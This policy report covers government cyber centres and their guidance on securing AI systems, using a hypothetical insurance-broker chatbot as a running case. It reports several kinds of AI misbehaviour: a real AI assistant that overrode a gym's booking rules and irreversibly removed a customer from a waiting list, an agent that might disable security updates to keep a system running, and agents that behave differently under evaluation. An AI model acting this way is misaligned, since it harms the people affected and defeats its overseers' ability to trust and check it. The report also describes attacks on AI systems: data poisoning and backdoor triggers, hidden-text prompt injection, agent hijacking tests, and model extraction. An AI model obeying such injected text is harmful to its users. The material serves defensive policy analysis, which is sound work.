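# Government cybersecurity advisory centres and guidance for AI systems: what they provide and how their effectiveness is judged

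## What a national cyber centre does and what securing an AI system means

A national cyber centre is a government body that advises organisations on cybersecurity and helps them with incidents. The United Kingdom's is the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), and the nearest American equivalent is the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Both originally focused on ordinary computers and networks. In the past few years, governments have also asked these centres, along with some newer bodies, to help companies protect AI systems.

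The government created the NCSC in 2016 by combining parts of MI5 and of GCHQ, the UK's signals intelligence agency, into one national technical authority. According to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, it brought together an arm of GCHQ that advised organisations on protecting their networks, a computer incident response team, a unit that assessed threats for government departments, and the cyber work of the centre for protecting national infrastructure. The NCSC's range of work reflects these origins. It writes guidance, monitors incidents, sends early warnings and helps victims recover.

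CISA launched in 2018. It belongs to the Department of Homeland Security rather than to an intelligence agency, as IT Pro's *What is the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA)* points out. CISA describes itself as the operational lead for federal cybersecurity and the national coordinator for protecting critical infrastructure, and its remit also includes physical security and emergency communications. In June 2026 Congress was considering cuts to its budget. *5 Reasons Why CISA Is Indispensable to America's Cyber Defense* (2026), from the Washington think tank FDD, argued that no other federal agency does the same work and that no single state, company or military command could take it over.

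### Advisers, regulators, standards bodies and intelligence agencies

The NCSC has the title of technical authority, but this gives it no power to punish anyone. Since 2018, the UK's Network and Information Systems Regulations have set security duties for operators of essential services such as power and water. *The National Framework*, Part 2 of the regulations, names GCHQ as the national point of contact and leaves oversight to separate "competent authorities" in each sector. For electricity, the energy regulator Ofgem inspects operators and can fine them. *Policy Guidance for the Implementation of the Network and Information Systems Regulations* (2023), from the UK energy ministry, DESNZ, states that all the NCSC's roles are advisory and that it will not take enforcement action.

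In practice, the NCSC's advice can also serve as a regulatory standard. Its Cyber Assessment Framework is a set of principles with indicators of good practice, and regulators may use it to judge whether an operator has met its legal duties. The energy ministry (DESNZ) keeps its voluntary work with industry separate from its regulatory team, presumably because companies are more candid with people who cannot fine them. It does not normally pass on what companies disclose, but it reserves the right to do so in cases of a possible breach of the regulations or a threat to life.

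A standards body, such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), works on measurement, tests and agreed terms. NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) catalogues attacks on AI systems and gives each a code number. The document has no legal force. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) issued guidance on AI supply chains jointly with agencies from seven other countries. The guidance labels attacks with NIST's codes so that readers in different countries can identify the same attack.

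Intelligence agencies gather information about adversaries and keep most of it secret. A cyber centre has to turn some of that information into warnings that people without security clearance can act on. This distinction isn't strict either, since the NCSC is part of GCHQ, and the co-signers of the Australian guidance include the US National Security Agency and South Korea's National Intelligence Service.

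### Where an attacker can reach a company chatbot

AI system security means protecting a model, its data and the software around it from theft, tampering and misuse. Suppose an insurance broker downloads a ready-made language model and trains it further on its own customer emails and a public collection of customer-service conversations. The broker connects the resulting chatbot to its policy documents and to the claim letters customers upload. It also gives the chatbot tools to look up a customer's record, send email from the firm's address and approve refunds of up to £200.

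When a customer asks something, the software around the model combines the firm's instructions, any relevant documents and the customer's message into one text, called the prompt. The model then continues that text a fragment at a time. If the continuation contains a request to use a tool, the software carries it out with the firm's credentials.

An attacker can start with the training data, before the chatbot exists. Data poisoning means maliciously altering data to change how the finished model behaves. For example, someone might add conversations to the public collection that always lead to a refund when the customer uses a certain odd phrase. If this works, the broker's model has a backdoor, meaning it behaves normally until a customer types the phrase. Altering the model itself for the same purpose is called model poisoning. The Australian Cyber Security Centre warns that the size and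 complexity of datasets make poisoning hard to detect. Comparing a file's digital fingerprint with the one its publisher supplies will show whether anyone changed the file after publication, but it can't detect poisoning that happened earlier.

Once the chatbot is running, attackers can reach it more easily through its inputs. Prompt injection means putting text into the prompt that the model treats as an instruction. In the direct form, the customer types the text. In the indirect form, the attacker plants it in something the chatbot will later process, such as a claim letter with white text on a white background. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C, a technical director at the NCSC, gives the example of a job applicant whose CV contains hidden text telling a recruiter's AI system to approve the candidate for interview. He wrote the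 post because he kept meeting security professionals who thought prompt injection was an old problem under a new name.

In SQL injection, the older problem, an attacker types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which pass the typed text to the database in a way that stops it from ever running as a command. David C argues that language models allow no equivalent, because a model receives the firm's rules and the stranger's letter as one text and only predicts what comes next. He calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", after an established class of flaw in which an outsider gets a privileged program to act on the outsider's behalf. Filters that block known phrases do little, since an attacker can reword without limit. He argues from how the models work, not from measurements, and he grants that researchers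 are trying to train models to put real instructions first. He concludes that firms can make prompt injection rarer and less harmful but should plan for some of it to succeed.

The harm from such an attack depends on the chatbot's permissions. According to David C, the worst case is whatever an attacker could do with direct access to the same tools. At the broker, the attacker could read any customer's record and email it anywhere. He recommends reducing a model's privileges to those of a given party while it processes text from that party, a rule that came out of an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. With a stranger's letter in the prompt, the chatbot could then do only what the broker would let the stranger do. Ordinary program code enforces the limit, so no wording in the letter can lift it.

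The model is also a file that can be stolen. Anyone who copies it has the whole product and can search it for weaknesses for as long as they like. The broker started from a free download, so it would lose mainly what its own training added, though that could include traces of customers' emails. For a company that has spent heavily on building a model from scratch, the file may be among the most valuable things it owns. Copying the file off a server requires an ordinary break-in, so it calls for ordinary defences. Model extraction is slower but requires no break-in. The attacker sends the model a large number of queries and builds an imitation from the answers. Related techniques recover pieces of the training data or establish whether a particular person's record was in it.

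Outside suppliers provided most of the broker's chatbot, and an attacker could get in through any of them. The Australian Cyber Security Centre counts data, models, software, infrastructure, hardware and outside services as parts of the AI supply chain. The downloaded model is an obvious worry because some file formats let an attacker include malicious code that runs as soon as someone loads the file. The Australian guidance cites 2025 research which found that such files were still appearing on popular sharing platforms without security checks flagging them. Unlike prompt injection, this problem has an easy remedy, which is to use formats that cannot carry executable code. These formats seldom have serious drawbacks.

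AI systems that classify images or filter spam face evasion attacks, in which someone alters an input just enough for the system to misclassify it. For example, an altered stop sign may be classified as a speed limit sign. Vassilev and colleagues noted in March 2025 that such predictive systems still made up most industrial uses of AI.

### AI system security, AI-enabled attacks and AI safety

All of the broker's problems so far are matters of AI system security. If a criminal uses an AI model to find a security flaw in the broker's old email server, that is an AI-enabled attack, meaning that the attacker uses AI as a tool, whether or not the target contains any. If the chatbot misinforms a customer about her policy and no attacker is involved, that is a wider problem of AI safety and reliability.

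The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) drew the same lines in 2024. Its *A call for views on the cyber security of AI* covered cyber risks to AI, and left AI safety and the cyber risks that stem from AI to other parts of government. But DSIT also called cybersecurity an essential precondition for the safety of AI systems. This is reasonable, because a model that outsiders can secretly retrain is not safe however well its makers trained it, and it is one reason official documents mix the subjects. Another reason is that one technique can serve several purposes. Vassilev and colleagues exclude failures that involve no attacker, such as plain inaccuracy, but their catalogue has entries for misuse and "misaligned outputs", because the methods that extract private data from a model can also make it produce output its developer meant to forbid.

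The third reason is organisational, since one centre handles all of it and reports on it together. *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms* (Woollacott, 2026) describes the NCSC's annual review of that autumn. The review says that using AI inside critical infrastructure has given attackers more to aim at, which is a point about AI system security. Its headline warning is about AI-enabled attacks, which it says could hit infrastructure repeatedly within two years. Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, said there could be an unprecedented rise in incidents, "not because AI has invented new ways to attack us" but because long-tolerated weaknesses have become easier to discover. The centre's own announcement, NCSC's *Cyber chief*, blames "tech on the cheap". The review also presents NCSC's *Cyber Shield* (2026), a programme to build AI agents that detect and respond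 to attacks, which is a defensive use of AI.

The difference matters when judging whether the help works, because replacing the broker's old email server responds well to Horne's warning but does nothing about hidden text in a claim letter.

### What a public body can offer

Help from public bodies comes in roughly seven kinds, and one body often provides several.

- Guidance is written advice on what to do. Most of it is voluntary, in the sense that ignoring it carries no penalty.
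- A code of practice sets out more briefly what a government expects of companies. The UK has a voluntary one for AI, which DSIT based on guidelines that the NCSC published with CISA and other partners in November 2023.
- Standards are technical requirements agreed through a standards organisation, which a buyer in any country can write into a contract. The UK government wanted its AI code to become one.
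- Testing means trying to break a system, or checking it against a baseline. The UK's AI Security Institute evaluates advanced models; Cyber Essentials, a government-backed certificate, covers the basic precautions of ordinary firms.
- Threat sharing tells organisations who is attacking and how. Besides the cyber centres, this is the business of information sharing and analysis centres (ISACs), membership bodies through which organisations exchange such information.
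- Vulnerability handling deals with flaws in software. A clearinghouse collects reports of them, checks and ranks them, and passes them to whoever can make the repair. Public alerts often follow: in autumn 2026 the NCSC was urging British organisations to act immediately on a flaw in PHP, a programming language that many websites use.
- Incident response is help during and after an attack. It is rationed. DESNZ cautions energy companies that the NCSC does not replace their own incident teams, and that how much it assists will depend on the cause and the impact.

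Once a centre has written a guide, any number of firms can use it, but they have to do all the work themselves. A response team does some of that work for them, but it helps far fewer firms.

### Output, uptake and outcome

Suppose a centre publishes a guide advising firms to limit what their chatbots can do, and holds 20 briefings on it. Output measures count what the centre produces, in this case one guide and 20 briefings. Uptake measures count how many firms know of the guide or act on it. Of 1,000 firms with chatbots, 400 have heard of it and 100 have cut their chatbot's permissions. Outcome measures record whether incidents or losses fall. In the year before the guide, 50 of the 1,000 firms lost money or data through their chatbot, and in the year after it 40 did.

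Even the drop from 50 to 40 would not show that the guide worked, because attackers may have turned to something else. If the 100 firms that followed the advice had fewer losses than the other 900, that would not prove it either. Those firms may already have been more careful, which is a selection effect.

Real figures are even harder to interpret. In the year to August 2025 the NCSC received 1,727 incident reports and gave support in 429 cases, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK* (2025). Those numbers measure the centre's workload. It classed 204 of the incidents as nationally significant, up from 89 the year before, which looks like a bad outcome. Joseph Jarnecki of RUSI, a London defence and security think tank, concluded from the rise in the most serious incidents that the threat was growing faster than defences were improving, while the NCSC did what it could within a limited mandate.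 He may well be right, but the totals alone cannot show how many incidents there would have been without the NCSC, and they cover cyber incidents in general rather than attacks on AI systems specifically.

People disagree about how governments should organise this help. Some would leave AI system security to the existing cyber centres, while others want dedicated AI security bodies. Some would put hands-on services ahead of written advice, and some would replace voluntary guidance with binding requirements. Much of the disagreement depends on five questions of fact: whether new bodies duplicate old ones or fill gaps, whether the advice matches how attackers target AI systems, whether organisations follow it, whether incidents fall when they do, and whether anyone can count AI security incidents well enough to know.

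## The case for leaving AI security to existing cyber centres

People who would leave AI security to the existing cyber centres argue that most attacks on computer systems in general also work against AI models, because a model runs on ordinary servers, communicates over ordinary networks and connects to other software. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), a paper by six agencies published by the Australian Cyber Security Centre (ASD's ACSC), tells organisations to handle AI security within their existing frameworks because "AI systems are fundamentally IT systems". NSA's *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024) says the person accountable for an organisation's cybersecurity in general should also be accountable for the cybersecurity of its AI systems.

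Existing cyber centres already have reporting lines, contacts in industry and some trust, all of which a new body would have to build. A company with a security problem also wants one place to ask for help. If customer emails leak from the insurance broker described earlier, its IT manager won't know at first whether they went out through the chatbot or the mail server, and shouldn't have to work that out before deciding whom to call.

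Anyone can check the claim about software against the centres' published guidance, but the claims about contacts and trust are harder to check, and supporters mostly just assert them.

### The joint guidance of 2023 to 2025

The UK's NCSC and CISA published *Guidelines for secure AI system development* in November 2023. Another 21 bodies signed it, from the French and German cyber agencies to Nigeria's IT development agency. The signatories came from 18 countries, including the whole G7, according to ITPro's *NCSC announces global guidelines on AI security*. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic were among the contributors. This is some evidence for the claim about contacts, although signing a document takes an agency little effort.

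The guidelines address "providers", meaning anyone who develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it into service under their own name. The broker counts as a provider even though it downloaded its model. The agencies want providers to take responsibility for the security of users further down the supply chain, because users can rarely see enough of a system to judge its risks.

The agencies kept the advice close to existing NCSC and NIST guidance on developing ordinary software, and divided it into four stages. In design, a provider identifies the threats, asks whether AI is the right tool for the task, and restricts the actions the AI component can trigger. In development, it checks its suppliers and keeps records of its data, models and prompts. Before deployment, it secures the servers and the model, prepares for incidents, and has people try to break the system. In operation,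 it logs inputs, watches for changes in behaviour, and tests major model updates as if they were new versions.

*Deploying AI Systems Securely* followed in April 2024. The NSA's AI Security Center led the work, with CISA, the FBI and the national cyber centres of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. The guidance is for organisations that run someone else's AI system on their own premises or in a private cloud. NSA (2024) named defence contractors and the owners of national security systems as the intended readers, but thought others could use it too. It expressly does not apply to organisations that only use AI systems deployed by others. It therefore covers the broker if the broker runs the downloaded model on its own servers, but would not if the broker had rented a finished chatbot from a vendor.

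Most of the 2024 advice is about securing a server, through steps such as installing patches, monitoring the network, requiring strong authentication and limiting administrators' access. Many items are marked with the code of the matching entry in the Cybersecurity Performance Goals, a minimum set of practices that CISA and NIST recommend to every organisation. The advice specific to AI includes getting a threat model from the system's developer, inspecting an imported model in an isolated environment before using it, and securing the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) so that two people are needed to access them.

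NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025) came out in May 2025 from the same agencies except Canada's. It addresses organisations that use AI in their daily operations, particularly defence contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure. The agencies were concerned about data from third parties, deliberately poisoned data, and data drift, in which incoming data gradually changes until it no longer resembles what the model learned from. They recommend ten actions:

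1. Use reliable sources and record where data came from.
2. Use checksums or similar codes to detect changes to data in storage or in transit.
3. Digitally sign the original data and each later revision.
4. Process data on trusted infrastructure that isolates sensitive operations.
5. Classify data by sensitivity and control access to it, normally giving a system's output the same classification as its input.
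6. Encrypt data.
7. Store it on certified devices.
8. Use privacy-preserving techniques, such as replacing real names with invented ones.
9. Erase drives securely before reusing or discarding them.
10. Keep repeating the risk assessment.

Eight of the ten actions on this list apply to almost any sensitive data and would be familiar to the administrator of a hospital database. The exceptions are the third, which extends to data for fine-tuning, and the eighth, which includes methods of training a model on several datasets without pooling them. A later passage on third-party models gives more specific advice. The agencies want a model's developer to certify that its training data contained no known compromised data, and they advise caution with any model that lacks such assurances. The broker may find nobody willing to certify a model that is free to download, and a certificate would cover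 only poisoning that somebody had already discovered.

### Later guidance on supply chains and AI agents

The Australian Cyber Security Centre published guidance on AI supply chains in October 2025 and updated it in March 2026. The guidance covers the risks that AI adds and refers readers to the centre's existing advice for general supply chain risks. For each risk, the centre gives a question to ask vendors, such as how they verify that nobody has compromised a saved model. It recommends quarantining and testing outside data, and getting an "AI bill of materials" that documents a system's components. It also describes a check for poisoning, in which an organisation trains several models on different data and investigates any that behave differently from the rest, but acknowledges that this may be impractical where the risk is low.

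CISA, the NSA, Australia's centre (ASD's ACSC) and the British, Canadian and New Zealand centres issued the May 2026 guidance on AI agents. An agent is an AI system that plans and takes actions through software tools without a person directing each step. According to Crowell & Moring's *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, the guidance was the first on cybersecurity from the five allied countries to deal specifically with agents. It addresses government, critical infrastructure and industry, and the agencies sort the risks into five groups.

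- Privilege risks come from giving an agent too much access. In the agencies' example, an attacker compromises a minor tool connected to a purchasing agent and uses the agent's authority to approve payments, which look legitimate in the logs.
- Design and configuration risks include checking permissions only at start-up, so that an attacker can exploit an approval that should have lapsed.
- Behaviour risks include an agent finding an unwanted shortcut. One told to maximise a system's uptime might disable security updates to avoid restarts.
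- Structural risks arise when agents trust one another and an error or a malicious instruction spreads between them.
- Accountability risks arise when several agents contribute to a decision and nobody can tell which of them caused a mistake.

The remedies again follow the stages of design, development, deployment and operation. An appendix lists precautions to take before introducing any agent. Almost all are ordinary, such as minimal access, credentials that expire when the job is done, and a tested incident plan. The agencies also tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and to consider whether they could abolish a repetitive process instead of automating it.

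Three months later, the Australian centre responded to a real case. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes an AI assistant that altered a gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo the removal. The centre pointed organisations to the section of the May guidance on unintended behaviour. No attacker was involved, so a centre set up to deal with attackers was now also advising on systems that go wrong on their own.

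### The advice applied to the broker's chatbot

Suppose the broker's chatbot uses a single credential that opens every customer record. All the agencies would tell the broker to restrict that access, for instance with a credential that opens only the logged-in customer's record and expires when the conversation ends. A sensible manager would set the same limits for a temporary worker in the call centre. Setting them requires no knowledge of language models, and they reduce the damage whether the attacker used hidden text, a stolen password or a programming error.

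Human approval for refunds is nearly as familiar, since many firms require a second signature on payments. The 2026 guidance also requires the system's designers or operators, rather than the agent, to decide which actions need approval, a condition that matters more for AI. Otherwise a fraudster could write a claim letter that both requests a refund and gets the model to classify it as too routine to need checking.

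The downloaded model is a harder case. UK NCSC and its partners advise treating an imported model as untrusted third-party code, which means scanning it and running it in isolation. These are ordinary security measures, and a scanner can find malicious code in the file, but it would miss a backdoor that consists only of altered weights. The broker could also test the model's behaviour, as the Australian centre recommends, but the tests would reveal the backdoor only if they happened to include the trigger phrase.

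The comparison with older software may even have misled people about prompt injection. In 2024 NSA and its partners said organisations could reduce the risk of malicious input by validating and sanitising what goes into the system, and gave prompt injection as an example. A reader who knew SQL injection could easily have taken this for a cure. Twenty months later David C wrote his post for the NCSC to counter that assumption. By May 2026 the six agencies claimed only that input controls can "partially mitigate" many of the common risks. The centres did correct the impression, but a firm that had relied on the 2024 advice alone would have been more exposed than it thought.

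### Ireland's attempt to make the advice checkable

A firm can read all this guidance and still have no way to show a board or an auditor that it has followed it. Ireland's national cyber centre (NCSC-IE) took up this problem in 2026 with *Securing AI Adoption in the Public Sector*. These advisory guidelines are for government departments and other public bodies, including small ones with no AI security specialists.

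Seven principles cover a system's life from design to retirement: informed design, keeping track of assets, security controls and suppliers, testing, oversight, maintenance, and safe disposal. Under each one, the centre lists questions that a project team can answer and support with a document. The questions include whether the team has tested a way to shut the system down safely, whether there is a written process for retesting after a model update, and who signed off the results before launch.

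The centre is also linking the principles to CyFun, a general cybersecurity framework that it already recommends to public bodies. For example, its questions on training correspond to three existing CyFun controls, and it adds one question about whether staff must complete AI training before they get access to the tools. A department that keeps training records for its CyFun assessment can reuse them and add only the information on AI training. The centre has also mapped a European standard for AI security to CyFun. That standard has 13 principles and 72 actions, which is a lot for a small public body to work through unaided.

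NCSC-IE calls the package a "single point of reference". It consists of a risk assessment, the guidelines, the full mapping to CyFun, and a spreadsheet in which a project team records the evidence for each control. In June 2026 the centre still listed the mapping and the spreadsheet as "coming soon", so departments received the risk assessment and guidelines first.

One of the centre's worked examples resembles the broker's chatbot. A large department that receives several hundred thousand public enquiries a year builds an assistant on an open-source model to answer them. The public version can draw only on information already cleared for release, and separate security zones isolate it from the version that staff use. The public version can explain the rules on entitlements but cannot decide anyone's case. Software strips possible hidden instructions from documents before they enter the knowledge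 base, and independent testers attack both the model and the servers before launch. The separation and the server testing would suit any public website, but the AI is the reason for stripping hidden instructions, attacking the model and setting some of the limits on its answers.

Evidence of this kind shows that a control exists but may not show that it works. One of the Irish questions is whether the team has secured its training data against poisoning "with validation checks applied". A team could truthfully answer yes even if its checks would miss a well-made backdoor. The centre also concluded from its own mapping that frameworks such as CyFun may need additional AI-specific controls. Even so, a department that must name an owner and attach a document for each control will find it harder to claim falsely that it follows the guidance.

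### NIST's profile and control overlays

NIST is attempting something similar with two publications that American security teams already use. The Cybersecurity Framework is a voluntary set of outcomes for managing cyber risk, and SP 800-53 is a long catalogue of specific controls that serves as a federal standard.

*Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) was published as a preliminary draft on 16 December 2025. According to Inside Privacy's *NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence*, the profile goes through the framework's existing outcomes and suggests what to consider for each of three subjects: securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attackers who use AI. An organisation can therefore plan for all three in one exercise, though only the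 first is AI system security. Comments closed at the end of January 2026. According to NIST, participants at a workshop that month discussed whether the profile would stay stable over time and the need for consistent terms. NIST planned to use the feedback in its next draft.

The work on the control catalogue takes the form of overlays, each of which adapts the catalogue's controls to one kind of system. Waters (2025) reported in *NIST Proposes New Cybersecurity Guidelines for AI Systems* that the plan was to cover technologies from large language models to predictive systems. In *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel*, NIST attributed the decision to build on existing frameworks to feedback from a workshop. Organisations would use the overlays alongside their existing controls, and NIST told them to use as many or as few of the suggestions as applied to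 them.

Progress has been slow. NIST had hoped to issue the first public draft early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025. In January 2026 it released the *COSAiS Predictive AI annotated outline* (2026), which sketches the first two documents and is still the latest draft on NIST's project page. The outline covers predictive AI, such as a system that scores insurance claims for likely fraud. Starting there is defensible because such systems are common in industry, but the outline offers the broker no guidance for its chatbot.

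NIST has made more progress on describing the attacks. On 9 November 2026, it released a draft of a new edition of its attack catalogue (NIST, 2026). The draft focuses on agents and is open for comment until 18 December. Its title uses "SI", short for "Super Intelligence", which federal documents now use in place of "AI".

Reusing an established framework should certainly save work for the companies that already use it. It has not obviously been quicker for NIST than starting afresh, though supporters of existing centres might expect it to be.

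### Two proposals to build on existing bodies

In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for a new information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC) for AI threats. IT-ISAC, the centre for the information technology industry, opposed the idea in *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*. It argued that AI is one of many tools attackers use, and that nobody has set up a separate ISAC for phishing or customised malware. Part of an ISAC's job is to look at all the threats together and tell members which matter most. The government can already share any intelligence it has about AI threats through trusted channels, and each industry's ISAC can work out what it means for its members.

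IT-ISAC has an interest in the outcome, since a new body would presumably compete with it for members and attention. Its strongest point is that nothing prevents the government from sharing what it knows now. Its comparison with phishing is weaker, because it works for AI as an attacker's tool, the post's main subject, but not for AI as a target. To warn the broker about a new way of manipulating its model, an ISAC would need information from people who study that model, and IT-ISAC doesn't explain how it would get that information through existing channels.

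A more ambitious proposal would put CISA in charge of cyber threats to the whole AI sector. Johnson (2026), in *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*, reported on a paper by Terrence Kelly and Jessica Maksimov for the non-profit Americans for Responsible Innovation. They want the US government to designate AI as critical infrastructure, as 16 sectors already are. The AI sector would include advanced models, the companies that develop them, data centres and specialised chips. They argue that many industries depend on a handful of models, so one attack could disrupt several sectors at once.

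Maksimov chose CISA over other agencies because it has a legal mission to protect infrastructure, already manages eight sectors, and can coordinate across government departments. Designation would give AI companies access to incident response, security software and tailored threat intelligence, often for free. Matt Hayden, a former Homeland Security official, told Johnson that he expected the most advanced models to be designated eventually, perhaps within an existing sector such as IT. But he also predicted that agencies would fight over which one would lead.

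The proposal makes good use of CISA's position, but those services need staff. Congress was considering cuts to the agency's budget two months before the paper appeared, and a team helping an AI developer can't help a water company at the same time. Most of the direct benefit would also go to developers and data centres. The broker would gain mainly if its suppliers became safer.

### Whether generic advice misses what is new

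A sceptic could draw much of the case against this view from the agencies' own 2026 guidance. ASD's ACSC and its partners acknowledge that rules designed for people do not always work for AI agents. Agents may behave differently during an evaluation, and existing lists of attacks may omit some that only agents face. The agencies warn that weaknesses in current evaluation methods can make it "nearly impossible" to validate an agent's security reliably. Checking each component separately is not enough, they say, because failures often come from the way components interact. If a security manager tests an agent as if it were a server, a clean result is therefore weaker evidence of security than it would be for a server.

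The agencies can fairly reply that they have told providers since 2023 to consider novel vulnerabilities alongside standard threats. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which NIST wrote with CISA and the NSA, takes the same approach to incidents during the training and testing of advanced models. The agencies can also point out that established methods suit some of the new problems. In June 2026 NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof that extends the logic of Gödel's incompleteness theorems to AI and supports continuous monitoring and updating as the model for AI security. Cyber centres have for years told organisations to monitor and update their systems.

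The gym incident also partly supports the agencies. An agent finding an unwanted shortcut is a new problem, but the booking system presumably accepted the changes because it did not enforce its own rules. That flaw is familiar, and a programmer can fix it without knowing anything about AI.

Where established controls do not cover a risk, the agencies resort to restricting what AI agents may do. If the broker literally followed their advice to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, it would have to disconnect its chatbot from customer records and probably from refunds. This would be safe, but it would remove most of the reason for having the chatbot. The advice also suggests that the agencies do not yet think existing controls are good enough for many of the uses companies want.

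The backdoored model is the hardest case for this view because the attack needs no break-in, the file matches the one its publisher released, and the chatbot uses only the permissions the broker gave it. The £200 limit would still cap each fraudulent refund, but it would not alert the broker to the attack.

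## The case for dedicated AI security bodies

A team with the right skills and access might have found the backdoor in the broker's model before anyone downloaded it. The team would have needed the developer's permission to search the training data, probe the model at length or look for suspicious patterns in its weights. Some people favour dedicated AI security bodies, meaning public bodies, or units within them, that exist specifically to test AI systems or advise on their security. They think a general cyber centre is badly placed to find such backdoors because testing the most advanced ("frontier") models takes scarce skills, secure access and the confidence of AI developers.

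Some evidence suggests that the skills to test AI models are scarce. The European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) acknowledges that most of the leading organisations that test models before release are based outside the EU. Every EU country has a national cyber authority, but this has evidently not been enough to produce model testers.

Secure access matters because testers often need a more dangerous version of a model than the public will get. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* reports that developers have given versions with reduced safeguards to the US Commerce Department's testing centre. These versions refuse fewer requests, so testers can measure what the model can do. They would also be more useful to a thief, so the testers need well-protected computers and vetted staff.

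Developers' confidence is harder to establish. Handing over an unreleased model means sharing some of their most valuable secrets, and they may hesitate if the recipient could fine them or has its own uses for the model.

A specialist team might still miss the backdoor. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, cite research by Anthropic in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models with up to 13 billion parameters. They describe two ways to look for one, testing the model's behaviour and analysing its weights, and call both "significantly underdeveloped". A dedicated body would have a better chance of finding it than the broker, and could also work on improving the methods.

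### What specialist testers have found

In January 2025 the Commerce Department's centre, then called the US AI Safety Institute, published results on agent hijacking, a form of indirect prompt injection. The centre used an existing set of tests in which an AI agent does ordinary office tasks while processing text that an attacker has planted. The strongest attack already in the set succeeded 11% of the time. Experts, including some from the UK's institute, then wrote new attacks for the model being tested, and the strongest succeeded 81% of the time. A company that ran only the standard tests would have thought its agent far safer than it was. This is relevant to the broker, whose chatbot reads claim letters from strangers.

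The same two institutes later tested OpenAI products. According to OpenAI's September 2025 account, the American testers found two new flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a version of the chatbot that operates a computer for the user. They first thought OpenAI's other defences made the flaws useless. But when they combined the flaws with a hijacking attack, they could take control of the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. The attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

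The two flaws in this case were conventional, and a good tester at a cyber centre might also have found them. The hijacking made them dangerous, which the testers saw because they understood both conventional flaws and hijacking. Supporters of dedicated bodies can reasonably argue that governments should pay for this combination of skills, though supporters of existing centres can reply that a cyber centre could hire the same people.

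Much of the testing is instead meant to measure how much a model could help an attacker. For instance, the European Commission cites research by the UK institute estimating that the length of cyber tasks models can complete without human help has been doubling over months rather than years. This is mainly evidence about AI-enabled attacks. It matters for the security of AI systems because a model that is good at hacking is a more attractive target for theft, but it doesn't show the broker how to protect its chatbot.

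### Where governments have put these bodies

The NSA announced its AI Security Center in September 2023 and placed it in the part of the agency that works with defence contractors. The center was meant to combine knowledge of weaknesses in AI systems with intelligence on the foreign states trying to exploit them. Its best-known products are the joint guidance documents of 2024 and 2025 already described. An intelligence agency can protect secrets, which helps with access, but it is less obviously suited to winning developers' confidence. Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, said in August 2026 that the agency wanted "access to all the models" and would take advantage of it. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) adds that the NSA has been trying out a version of Anthropic's Mythos model. It cites New York Times reporting that the uses include evaluating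 how well the model finds weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks. The NSA may therefore also use the models that developers give it to test.

The UK put its body in a civilian department, DSIT. It began in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, when the government narrowed its focus to serious risks with security implications. It tests models by agreement with developers, often before release, and publishes research and free testing software. It has no power to demand access to a model or stop a release. The NCSC still advises ordinary organisations on AI security, so a British company with a chatbot would normally deal with the NCSC rather than the institute.

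The American counterpart is part of NIST, within the Commerce Department. It was first called the US AI Safety Institute, then the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and since autumn 2026 it has been the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In May 2026 it signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, having already signed them with OpenAI and Anthropic. By then it had run more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to The Decoder.

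In November, CAISI had no permanent leader, according to an Associated Press story that ABC News published as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The government had hired and fired one director within days in April, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The centre's allocation is $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its UK counterpart gets. It has also stopped publishing its research. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that officials told the centre to pause its public reports while the government carried out a new executive order.

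In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House. Two former officials later told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had been asked to report there informally. Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Both views are speculative, but the end of publication has already done harm, because other countries and smaller companies can no longer learn from the tests.

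Japan has partly followed the British and American design. Its AI Safety Institute, which opened in February 2024, is a specialist unit, but it sits inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a government-backed body that already worked on cybersecurity and handled reports of software flaws. The institute's early products were guides to evaluating AI systems and to red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to break them. Japanese companies can use these guides without any agreement with the government. Singapore instead divides the work between its Cyber Security Agency, which wrote the country's guidelines on securing AI systems, and a university research centre, which serves as its AI safety institute.

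### What the EU plans to add

The European Commission's plan of July 2026 contains three projects. The first is an EU capacity for evaluating AI models, which is due in 2027 and must cover cybersecurity. The Commission will issue a call for someone to set it up. The evaluators would assess what models can do and whether developers' precautions work, and would support the Commission's AI Office, which enforces the EU's AI Act. They would not certify that a model complies with the law.

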